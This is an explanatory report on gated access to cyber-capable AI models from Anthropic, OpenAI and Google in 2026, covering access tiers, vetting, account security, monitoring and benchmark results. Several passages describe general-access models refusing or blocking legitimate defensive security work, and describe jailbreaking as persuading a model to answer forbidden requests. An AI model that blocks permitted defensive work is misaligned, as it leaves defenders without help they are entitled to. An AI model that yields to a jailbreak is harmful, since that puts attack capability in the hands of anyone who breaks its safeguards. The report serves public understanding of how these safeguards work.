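# Restricted cyber-capable AI models: whether organisations can put them to use, and who gains from gated access

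## What are restricted cyber models, and why are they held back?

A restricted cyber model is an AI model that its maker limits to approved users because of its hacking capabilities. It may be a model available only to those users, or a version of a publicly available model with looser safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have both released AI on these terms since April 2026. Under this arrangement, called gated access, applicants must prove who they are and accept conditions before the company grants them permission. A general-access model is open to any paying customer, with the maker's standard safeguards in place.

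The concern behind restricting access is that a model that can help a bank find vulnerabilities in its software could also help a thief find them.

### Flaws, exploits and safeguards

Nearly all software contains mistakes, and a vulnerability is a mistake that an attacker could use. OpenBSD, an operating system that runs firewalls and has a reputation for being unusually secure, had a vulnerability for 27 years that let anybody who could connect to an OpenBSD machine over a network crash it. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's first restricted model, found the flaw in early 2026, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Until then it was a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's own developers. The developers published a patch, the change to the code that removes a flaw, on 25 March. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos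 to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, tracked down the patch and found a single new check among lines of code that were 25 to 27 years old.

An exploit is working code, or a series of steps, that makes use of a vulnerability. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from a "proof-of-concept", which demonstrates that someone can reach or reproduce a bug. An exploit goes further and gives the attacker something they did not have before. For example, a proof-of-concept for a web browser bug might make a tab crash, while an exploit for the same bug might let the attacker run their own programs inside the tab.

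Makers try to keep a model from doing this for the wrong people in two main ways. They train the model to refuse certain requests, and they run separate programs, called safeguard classifiers, that check what users ask and what the model produces. For example, when a customer asks Anthropic's general-access model Claude Fable 5 about some risky topics, the safeguards pass the question to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer, as Anthropic explained when it launched Fable 5.

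Refusals can be very broad. In OpenAI's tests, the general-access model GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 1.5% of requests tied to advanced security work, such as bypassing a login, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. A less restricted version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered 95%. OpenAI also offers vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the surrounding guardrails, which answered 2%. Removing the guardrails changed very little, so almost all of the blocking on these requests came from the model's training.

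These controls depend on the maker running the model on its own servers. Anyone can download the files of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3, released in 2024. They can then leave out the classifiers and retrain the model not to refuse, and the maker cannot recall it.

### Why a maker cannot remove the dangerous half

People in the field call hacking skill dual use, meaning it serves both defence and attack. A request to list the memory errors in a piece of code reads the same whether the sender plans to fix them or exploit them.

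Defence and attack overlap in the work as well as the wording. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to notice it, work out which inputs trigger it, and show that it is real, because software maintainers have little time for false alarms. An attacker does all of this too. Even the finished patch is useful to an attacker, since it shows which lines were wrong. In ExploitBench, a test that Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built, a model is given the patch for a known bug and an old build of V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and has to produce an exploit.

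Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* attributes Mythos Preview's strength in security to its general ability to understand and change complex software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, sees hacking ability across the industry as increasingly a by-product of progress in programming and in working without supervision, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. A company that wanted to train the ability out would probably have to make its model worse at writing code, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

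Still, defenders' and attackers' work overlap only partly, and the difference matters for what happened in April. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model Anthropic had on sale before Mythos Preview, could find flaws but could hardly ever exploit them. It produced a working exploit from vulnerabilities it had found in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts. In a rerun of the experiment, quoted by Willison, Mythos Preview produced 181. ExploitBench shows a similar jump. Every model in the comparison could trigger the bugs, but Mythos Preview also ran code of its own choosing on 21 of the 41. Only one other model managed this, on two bugs and with custom tooling. For a while, then, AI was much better at defenders' work than at attackers'. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, name the end of that gap as a primary reason for not putting Mythos Preview on general sale.

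### April 2026

The cyber programmes of 2026 borrow from two older ideas, staged release and structured access. In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group of users or a weak version of the model, then adds users or releases stronger versions. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. It first published only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. Larger versions followed over the year, and OpenAI released the complete model in November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. But OpenAI could not take a version back once its files were on the internet. In 2022 the researcher Toby Shevlane described an alternative called "structured access", in which the developer keeps the model on its own machines and people use it through a controlled connection. The developer can then set different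 rules for different users and change them later.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to Project Glasswing, a group that included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

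Anthropic said it restricted Mythos Preview because the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, nearly all without human steering. It expected other developers, some of whom might be less careful, to reach the same level before long, and argued that defenders should use the time before then to prepare. Anthropic also admitted that it did not yet have safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs, and it planned to test new ones on a less capable model first. Its long-term aim was to sell models of this class to everybody.

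When a company calls its product too dangerous to sell, it also advertises it, as critics had said about GPT-2. Willison made the same point about Mythos Preview but still sided with Anthropic. He cited two veteran open-source maintainers, Greg Kroah-Hartman of the Linux kernel and Daniel Stenberg of the data-transfer tool curl, who had both said that the AI-written bug reports they received had recently stopped being junk. Their testimony is good evidence that AI in general had become useful for finding flaws. It is weaker evidence about Mythos Preview, because most of those reports presumably came from models that anyone could already buy.

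A week later, on 14 April, OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a different kind of restricted model. It was a version of GPT-5.4, which was already on general sale, with further training that made it refuse less and added skills such as analysing a finished program without its source code. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) gives this permissiveness as the reason for limiting access. OpenAI considered its existing safeguards good enough for broad release of its current models, but thought a model with fewer safeguards should go to a smaller group of users it knew more about. It planned to admit thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams to its wider access programme, far more than Anthropic had admitted, though only the highest tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber. OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

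### From withheld models to withheld permissions

The main releases since then, all in 2026:

- 7 May: OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, two weeks after releasing GPT-5.5 itself, as it announced in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).
- 9 June: Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. Mythos 5 then became unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it to a set of US organisations once the US government had lifted export controls on it.
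- August: OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber and split Daybreak, its programme for defenders, into two tiers. It also delayed its next model, Astra, because, as OpenAI put it, early tests could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability.
- 1 September: Anthropic replaced its pair with Fable 5.1 for all and Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported. On the same day OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating for Astra and said that it would sell the model widely while limiting its most advanced hacking abilities.
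- 6 October: Anthropic opened a larger verification programme with three access tiers.
- 9 November: Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.
- Mid-November: OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, also with a Critical rating.

In April only the chosen group could use Mythos Preview, even for work unrelated to security. Nine weeks later Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked on how quickly the release followed the company's statement that no existing safeguards were sufficient.

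Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Both cost $8 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $40 per million output tokens, compared with $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview in April. A security team that passes the vetting for Mythos gets a model that is no more capable than Fable but keeps working when the task turns to exploits. The distinction is a little less clear at OpenAI, whose "Cyber" versions have had extra training. But OpenAI had been selling its models to the public and restricting permissions since the spring, so the change of approach is mostly Anthropic's.

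Safeguards matter much more now that outsiders can buy the general-access version and try to jailbreak it, which means persuading it to answer forbidden requests. In April, an outsider who wanted Mythos Preview's abilities had to steal the model or get into a partner's account. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests on the company's own jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring add further protection, so the 8.5% it did not refuse is not the share of attackers who succeed, but it is still large enough to be a concern. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that the company acknowledged some of the lost work would be defensive.

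### What the strongest models could do by December 2026

OpenAI rates a model Critical if it can do either of two things without human help: find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working exploits for them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only the goal. OpenAI applied this rating to its own product, so an outside test is worth having.

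AISI published one on 1 December, using a cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. For comparison, AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts.

The December range, Zero Energy, was meant to be much harder. AISI spent five months on it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for the models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that this one had no deliberate way in.

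GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. One run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

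The conditions favoured the models in several ways. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. The network ran automated protection software but had no security staff and no incident response, human or AI. A mistake in the network's configuration also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, which let them skip a stage of the attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists further limits: one of Windows' built-in protections was off for technical reasons, the software lacked the latest patches, and the small network had none of the cloud services that most organisations now use.

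The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these. Fifteen hours is a long time to go unnoticed in a monitored network, and the test cannot show whether the models would have avoided detection. The effect of the extra access is harder to judge because AISI has no runs without it for comparison. Other omissions mean the test may understate what the models can do. As Zorz notes, better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could all have improved the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

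## Who can get access, to what, and on what terms?

AISI ran its December tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Ordinary customers cannot ask for that, but they can apply to have the safeguards loosened under rules that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. Both companies sort successful applicants into access tiers, which determine which models they can use and which requests those models will carry out. At either company, an individual with a paid subscription can apply for the lowest tier and will have to pass an identity check. The higher tiers are only for organisations.

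### Anthropic's three tiers

About 50 organisations had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing in April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced roughly 150 more in June, based in over 15 countries. Many were in industries barely represented in the first group, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic looked for organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was still adding operators of critical infrastructure alongside US government partners in August.

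Anthropic ran a separate Cyber Verification Program for people whose security work its safeguards kept blocking. Until October the program had a single level and covered only Opus and Sonnet, two families of general-access models. In a September approval e-mail, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), Anthropic told the applicant that it had adjusted the safeguards to allow the uses described in the application.

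On 6 October Anthropic brought the two schemes together. The programme now has three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out:

- **Defense Access** is for investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software, and checking whether reported vulnerabilities are real. Individuals and organisations can both apply.
- **Red Team Access** is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission in order to find weaknesses, which is called penetration testing or red teaming. It also covers writing exploits. An organisation can give it to at most 75 people.
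- **Specialized Access** is for authorised attacks on systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and the networks that move money between banks. The limit is 25 people, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Glasswing's members are moving into this tier and need no new approval for current models.

Anthropic steers most companies that run power grids to Defense Access, because most of their work is defensive. Running a grid does not by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access.

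Every tier includes Mythos 5.2. Freelance researchers had little chance of using a Mythos model in April, but in December they can apply with an ordinary paid plan, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

Some activities remain off limits in all three tiers, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Approval does not change the safeguards on other subjects, such as biology. Anthropic warns that the safeguards may still block some work that a customer's tier allows.

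### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI's programme, called Trusted Access for Cyber in the spring, is now called Daybreak. The lower tier, Blue, loosens the safeguards on some general-access models for defensive work. The upper tier, Red, is for authorised attack testing and advanced vulnerability research, and adds the "Cyber" models.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), which introduced the two tiers in August, shows how they differed. OpenAI asked several models for a Mac program that would bypass the system's password prompts and decrypt Chrome's saved cookies. Cookies can keep a person logged in to websites, so a thief would want them too. GPT-5.6 Sol refused, with or without Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, complied. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, also refused, even though OpenAI offered it only to approved security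 teams.

Blue's benefits depend on the model. Under OpenAI's rules at the end of November, Blue customers get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models. Blue changes nothing on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6 Astra and the 6.1 models also keep their standard safeguards under Blue, unless the user's organisation has Red approval. A Blue customer therefore has to choose between OpenAI's newest models and its more permissive ones, a choice that Anthropic's Defense customers do not face.

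Red organisations get fewer refusals on all of these models and can use GPT-5.6-Cyber. They need a second approval for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and check exploitable flaws while keeping to the scope researchers set. OpenAI plans to give every Red customer access to it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Only customers who already had GPT-5.5-Cyber can still use it, and on 1 February 2027 OpenAI will withdraw it from its API, the connection through which customers' own software uses a model.

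Even after approval, the restrictions stay in place until an administrator switches Daybreak on for particular people or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user must then also turn it on before making a request. On Anthropic's business plans, an administrator similarly assigns access to a role or a separate workspace. On its smaller Team plan, however, access applies to every user in the organisation.

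### Google's limited release

Google also restricted a model, but only for about two weeks. It announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and described it as its strongest model, with particular strength in cybersecurity (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). At first only cyber defenders could use it (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). On 10 November Google opened it to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

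This was a staged release with a very short first stage. Google does not appear to have published who counted as a defender, what defenders had to prove, or whether any of them still have a less guarded version. An organisation that wanted to be in the first group next time would have little guidance on how to qualify.

### What applicants have to prove

Anthropic checks an individual's government-issued photo ID and may ask for a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, collects and stores both, and Anthropic can look at the records when it needs to, for example to review an appeal. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes what its security team does.

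Red Team Access requires more evidence, and the amount depends on the applicant. A company's own red team must show that the company has a serious security programme. Either a current certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or a scheme that has run for at least a year and pays outsiders who report flaws is enough. The company must also name the team and its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and give evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report.

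A specialist testing firm can qualify with one credential in its own name, such as accreditation from a body like CREST or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Small firms with neither can instead show a year-old business registration, public information about their services, two certified testers and a recent piece of client work. These are reasonable tests of whether a firm exists and is competent, but weaker tests of intent, since a skilled firm with bad plans could pass them.

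According to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic also considers the legal environment in which an applicant works and the risk that a third party could compel the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on.

Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but reviews have taken longer because of demand. It gives no target for Specialized Access. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get it while they wait, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

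OpenAI publishes much less than Anthropic about how it judges organisations. It may ask about their security capabilities, their planned work and the account they will use. It also weighs their ability to strengthen security more widely. Unlike Anthropic, it does not list the evidence it accepts, so an organisation preparing a Red application has to guess how much is enough. OpenAI also says that buying its services does not guarantee admission.

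### Protecting the account

Anyone who breaks into an approved account can use the model with its loosened restrictions. Passwords are a weak defence, even when combined with texted codes, because a phishing site that imitates the sign-in page can collect both. A hardware security key, a small device that the user plugs in or taps, resists phishing because it works only with the genuine site.

OpenAI requires one from every individual Daybreak user. It first set a deadline of 1 September and later gave existing users until 1 October. OpenAI describes the setup as a sequence:

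1. The applicant signs in to a paid account and turns on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and texted codes.
2. The applicant registers at least two secure ways to sign in. One must be a physical key that meets the FIDO2 standard.
3. The applicant saves recovery keys and signs in again.
4. The applicant passes an identity check.
5. The applicant chooses the hardware key to use for Daybreak, then waits for a decision.

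A passkey (a sign-in credential that replaces a password) stored on a phone or in a password manager does not count, because OpenAI wants one that nobody can copy off the device. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account for good, because OpenAI's support staff cannot bypass the protection.

Organisations follow a separate process. In May OpenAI let them declare that their company-wide sign-in system resisted phishing. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses, so a stolen credential should not work from anywhere else.

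Anthropic currently asks Defense Access organisations to use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. From 15 December, the method they use must resist phishing. Anthropic is also phasing out long-lived API keys, strings of characters that let a program use the model without anyone signing in. Anyone who copies a key can use it. Organisations must now replace their keys at least every seven days, and after 15 December Defense customers must switch to credentials that expire automatically.

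The two higher tiers already require phishing-resistant sign-in, background checks on staff, devices that the organisation controls, and limits on what its machines can connect to. Specialized Access adds single sign-on (one managed login for all the organisation's systems) and malware protection.

Anthropic enforces some of these conditions automatically and takes the applicant's word for others. Its console keeps a workspace inactive until the settings for keys meet the tier's rules, and if an organisation exceeds its user limit, every workspace loses access until the number of users comes down. Anthropic asks the organisation to attest to background checks, which are harder to verify from outside.

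### Monitoring, price and removal

Vetting cannot establish what a customer will do later, so both makers also monitor how customers use the models. Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Automated systems flag suspicious use, and by default people review the flags. The 30-day retention can be an obstacle for a bank or hospital whose rules forbid outside companies to keep its data. Some large customers have a zero data retention exemption, under which the maker does not store what they send, and eligible ones can keep the exemption for now. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would store the records on the customer's infrastructure and run automated checks on them there.

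Approval for Daybreak does not include zero data retention, which OpenAI handles separately. Customers with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber through the API.

Side by side, the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI had in force at the start of December look like this:

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Defense Access only | Blue only, from age 18 |
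| Organisations | All three tiers | Blue and Red; GPT-6 Cyber needs a further approval |
| Models | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in every tier | Blue: GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older models with fewer refusals. Red: newer models with fewer refusals, plus GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Defensive work | Defense Access | Blue |
| Authorised attack testing | Red Team; Specialized for the most critical systems | Red |
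| Checks | Photo ID; business registration; evidence of security work for higher tiers | Identity check for individuals; organisation's capabilities and planned work |
| Account security | Multi-factor sign-in, phishing-resistant from 15 December in Defense and already in higher tiers; short-lived keys | Physical FIDO2 key for individuals; separate onboarding for organisations; approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |
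| Data | Retention required, with exemptions | Zero retention not included by default |
| Price | Mythos 5.2 from $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens | Usage charges on OpenAI's API price list |
| Grounds for removal | Activity that breaks Anthropic's policies; serving customers without approval | Individuals: loss of the required key, security settings or paid plan. All: use outside the approved scope or policies |

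Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires customers to have a large budget to use its restricted models. Mythos 5.2 costs the same per token as Fable 5.2, although subscribers on Anthropic's cheapest paid plan must buy usage credits to use Mythos. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* refers customers to the general API price list, and its *Daybreak* offers $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to groups such as local governments and community banks.

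The companies have wide discretion to take access away. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw it at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. At OpenAI, an individual can lose approval just by removing the only qualifying key from their account, and must then reapply with no guarantee of success. OpenAI also removed some individual Blue users after finding a fault in its verification process, and apologised to them. Support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. A security team that relies on one of these models for its daily work should probably have an alternative.

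### Getting the results without the access

An organisation that cannot pass the vetting, or does not want to run such a model itself, can hire a firm that has access. That firm needs a further agreement to serve clients, because a standard approval at either company covers only work for the approved customer's own purposes, on systems it owns or has permission to test.

OpenAI's Daybreak Cyber Partner Program lets partner firms use its models on behalf of clients. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (OpenAI, 2026) lists consultancies such as Accenture, KPMG and PwC, testing specialists such as NCC Group and SpecterOps, and makers of security products such as CrowdStrike, Cisco and Cloudflare. They can use Blue or Red, depending on the work, to look for a client's vulnerabilities, test its defences or help it recover from an attack. The partner agrees the limits of the job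 with the client and reviews the findings, but does not give the client access to the model. OpenAI's engineers help partners build and test these services, including the safeguards, before launch.

Anthropic's rules for firms that serve clients depend on how directly those clients use the model. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and give the client a finished product, such as a report or repaired code. The client never sends the model a request or sees its raw answers. A firm can also apply to sell a "constrained" product, in which clients use a tool built on the model but cannot direct the model. Anthropic allows this only with Defense Access and data retention on. It does not yet accept applications for products that let clients give the model their own instructions. Each service needs its own approval and a company officer's sign-off, and offering one without approval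 is grounds for removal.

Anthropic also sells access to Mythos through its own product, Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. Customers on its Enterprise plans have been able to use Mythos 5 in the product since August, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, and the product now runs on Mythos 5.2. Customers benefit from the model's ability to find flaws but cannot use it for other work.

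Organisations that use Claude through another company's software may still have to go through Anthropic's vetting. Customers of Cursor, a programming tool, can turn on Claude models with loosened cyber safeguards, but they must first apply to Anthropic, which sets all the terms, according to Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards*.

A small organisation without a security team is probably better off using a partner, even if it could pass the vetting itself, because someone experienced has to judge the results. The drawbacks are the partner's fee and a loss of control. The client depends on the partner to ask the right questions, and information about its weak points passes through two outside companies, the partner and the model's maker.

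### One patched server, tier by tier

A company that has patched one of its own web servers may want to confirm that an attacker can no longer use the old flaw. In May, OpenAI published a demonstration of a similar case, using a publicly known flaw in React Server Components, software for building websites. The models are now out of date, but the demonstration shows how the same request gets different answers at different tiers.

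OpenAI first asked for a working exploit based on the public notice, so that a defender could check the fix in a controlled environment. GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards refused. It offered instead to write rules for spotting attacks in server logs and a tool that checks which software version a server is running. With Trusted Access, the same model built a deliberately vulnerable practice server and an exploit that worked on it.

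The second request was to try the exploit on a live server at a given address. This time GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access refused and suggested a way to check the company's servers without an exploit, while GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program to attack live targets. However, OpenAI showed a break-in on the practice server, so the example is better evidence that the model will comply with such requests than that a live test succeeded.

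Neither request contained proof that the user owned the server. The answers differed because of the vetting, the customer's promise to test only what it was allowed to test, and the monitoring afterwards.

Under December's rules, the company's options would be roughly these:

- **General access.** A model such as Fable 5.2 can review the patch, check the server's settings and look for related mistakes in the company's own code. It may stop when asked to show that an exploit works. The company would learn that it had installed the right fix, but it would not see an attack fail.
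- **Defense Access or Daybreak Blue.** Both cover validation, so the team can expect help to test the flaw on an isolated copy of the server. If the attack works on an unpatched copy and fails on a patched one, the team has good evidence that the fix works. It should not count on help with attacking the live server. In August OpenAI gave attack tests on systems in live use as an example of what GPT-5.6 Sol still refused under Blue.
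- **Red Team Access or Daybreak Red.** The team can run an authorised attack on the live server itself. This could reveal problems that a copy would hide, such as a second machine that nobody patched.
- **Specialized Access or GPT-6 Cyber.** The company needs neither for an ordinary web server. Specialized Access would matter if the server were part of, say, a payment network between banks and Red Team Access still blocked the test. GPT-6 Cyber is a stronger model for work that Red already permits.

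The boundary between the lower and upper tiers is inexact. Anthropic puts "validation" in Defense Access and "exploit development" in Red Team Access, but a team may have to write an exploit to validate a fix. If the model refuses, Anthropic advises checking that an administrator has assigned the access and that the work falls within the tier. OpenAI asks customers to report clearly defensive requests that it has blocked.

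A volunteer who maintains open-source software alone can get access to a model for testing on an isolated copy of the software. Neither company accepts individual applications for the tiers that cover live attacks, so the volunteer would need an approved testing firm, or a human tester working without a restricted model, to carry one out.

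## How much does a restricted model add to what anyone can buy?

A restricted model can improve on a general-access model in two ways. It may be more capable, succeeding at tasks the other model attempts but fails, or it may refuse fewer requests. A team considering applying needs to know which it would get, because if the models differ only in what they refuse, a team whose requests are rarely refused has little to gain from access.

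### Ability or permission?

When Project Glasswing began in April, it gave organisations access to Mythos Preview, which was far better at writing exploits than anything on general sale. In June, Anthropic began selling Fable and Mythos as two versions of one model, and since then restricted access has mainly provided permission to do work that Fable's safeguards block. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the safeguards, and in those sessions Fable performed effectively as well as Mythos.

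That average covers all of Fable's customers, most of whom were presumably not doing security work. A penetration tester would trigger the safeguards much more often. Fable 5 made no progress on a set of hacking tests that Anthropic ran in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to the weaker Opus 4.8.

OpenAI's first restricted cyber model was mainly more permissive, and later ones also added some ability. OpenAI previewed the first GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, having trained it mainly to allow more requests, and did not expect it to beat ordinary GPT-5.5 on every security test. A full version followed in June with better scores. OpenAI then gave GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber extra training in skills such as finding zero-days, while Daybreak Blue is only more permissive.

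Google gave defenders a head start of about two weeks with Gemini 4 Carbon. Riley (2026) notes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* that Google had also given vetted defenders first access to an earlier model, Gemini 4 Argon, in September.

### Mozilla's 271 flaws

The best-known evidence of greater ability comes from the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 271 security flaws in Firefox 150 that it had found with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, that was over ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, a general-access model. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that the earlier number was 22.

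The two numbers come from very different efforts. The 22 flaws came from a two-week engagement, according to VPN Central's *Claude Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 Firefox vulnerabilities ahead of Firefox 150*. After fixing the first flaws that Anthropic sent them, Mozilla's engineers built their own harness, the software that lets a model run tests and check its results, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. They tested it with Opus 4.6, then spread the work over many virtual machines, each searching for flaws in a single file. They also connected it to Mozilla's system for removing duplicates, judging severity and shipping fixes. Much of this was in place before Mythos Preview arrived.

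So Mozilla changed both the model and the harness between the 22 and the 271, and probably also used far more computing time. Mozilla credits both better models and better harnessing.

A fair comparison would run both models through the same harness, on the same code, with the same budget. Mozilla has not published one, but its April figures allow a rough estimate. It fixed 423 security bugs in that month's releases, including the 271 found by Mythos Preview and 41 reported by outsiders. The other 111 were split roughly evenly between more bugs found by Mythos Preview, bugs found by other models in the same harness, and bugs found by other methods. So Mythos Preview found about 308 bugs, and the other models found about 37.

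Even this eight-to-one ratio is hard to interpret. Mozilla does not say how long it ran each model, and a new model would naturally get more computing time. But Opus 4.6 had already searched some of the code, so Mythos Preview may have been looking for bugs that Opus 4.6 had missed. Mozilla's engineers found that better models improved the whole process, from finding a bug to demonstrating it and explaining its impact. Mythos Preview was very probably better at this work, but the evidence does not show whether it was twice as good or ten times as good.

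Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, meaning that normal behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them, 80 moderate and 11 low. It generally bases these ratings on the type of crash, and assumes that an attacker with enough time could exploit it, rather than building an exploit to confirm. An attacker usually needs more than one flaw to take over Firefox, because the browser runs each site's code in a sandbox, a process with few privileges, and escaping it requires another flaw. The total is therefore the number of flaws fixed, and nobody knows how many attacks those fixes prevented.

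Several other Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic does not say how they were finding bugs before. If they had relied on human testers and older tools, they could have got some of that gain from a model on general sale.

### OpenAI's Cyber models against its ordinary ones

OpenAI has run its own tests comparing its Cyber models with general-access models of the same generation, which is closer to what an applicant wants to know. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives OpenAI's June scores, and Bot Mutiny reports its November score for GPT-6 Cyber.

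| Test | What it measures | Cyber model | General-access model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, June | Reproducing known flaws | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 85.6% | GPT-5.5: 81.8% |
| ExploitGym, June | Turning known flaws into working exploits | GPT-5.5-Cyber: 39.5% | GPT-5.5: 25.95% |
| ExploitGym, November | The same task, in OpenAI's rebuilt version | GPT-6 Cyber: 48.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 42.4% |
| Advanced security requests, August | How often the model does what the user asks | GPT-5.6-Cyber: 95.0% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 1.5% (2.0% with Blue) |

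In June the Cyber version was only slightly better at reproducing flaws but much better at exploiting them. Most defenders need to reproduce flaws more often than they need to exploit them.

ExploitGym, an academic benchmark, tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into an exploit that runs the attacker's own code in a controlled environment. It does not test finding or fixing vulnerabilities. Refusals count as failures, so they may account for some of the gap between a Cyber model and an ordinary one. OpenAI rebuilt its version of the test during the summer to isolate the models more securely, so scores from before and after are not comparable. OpenAI found GPT-5.6-Cyber better than its predecessor when it tested the two together, even though the newer model's 32.1% on the rebuilt test is lower than the older model's 39.5% in June.

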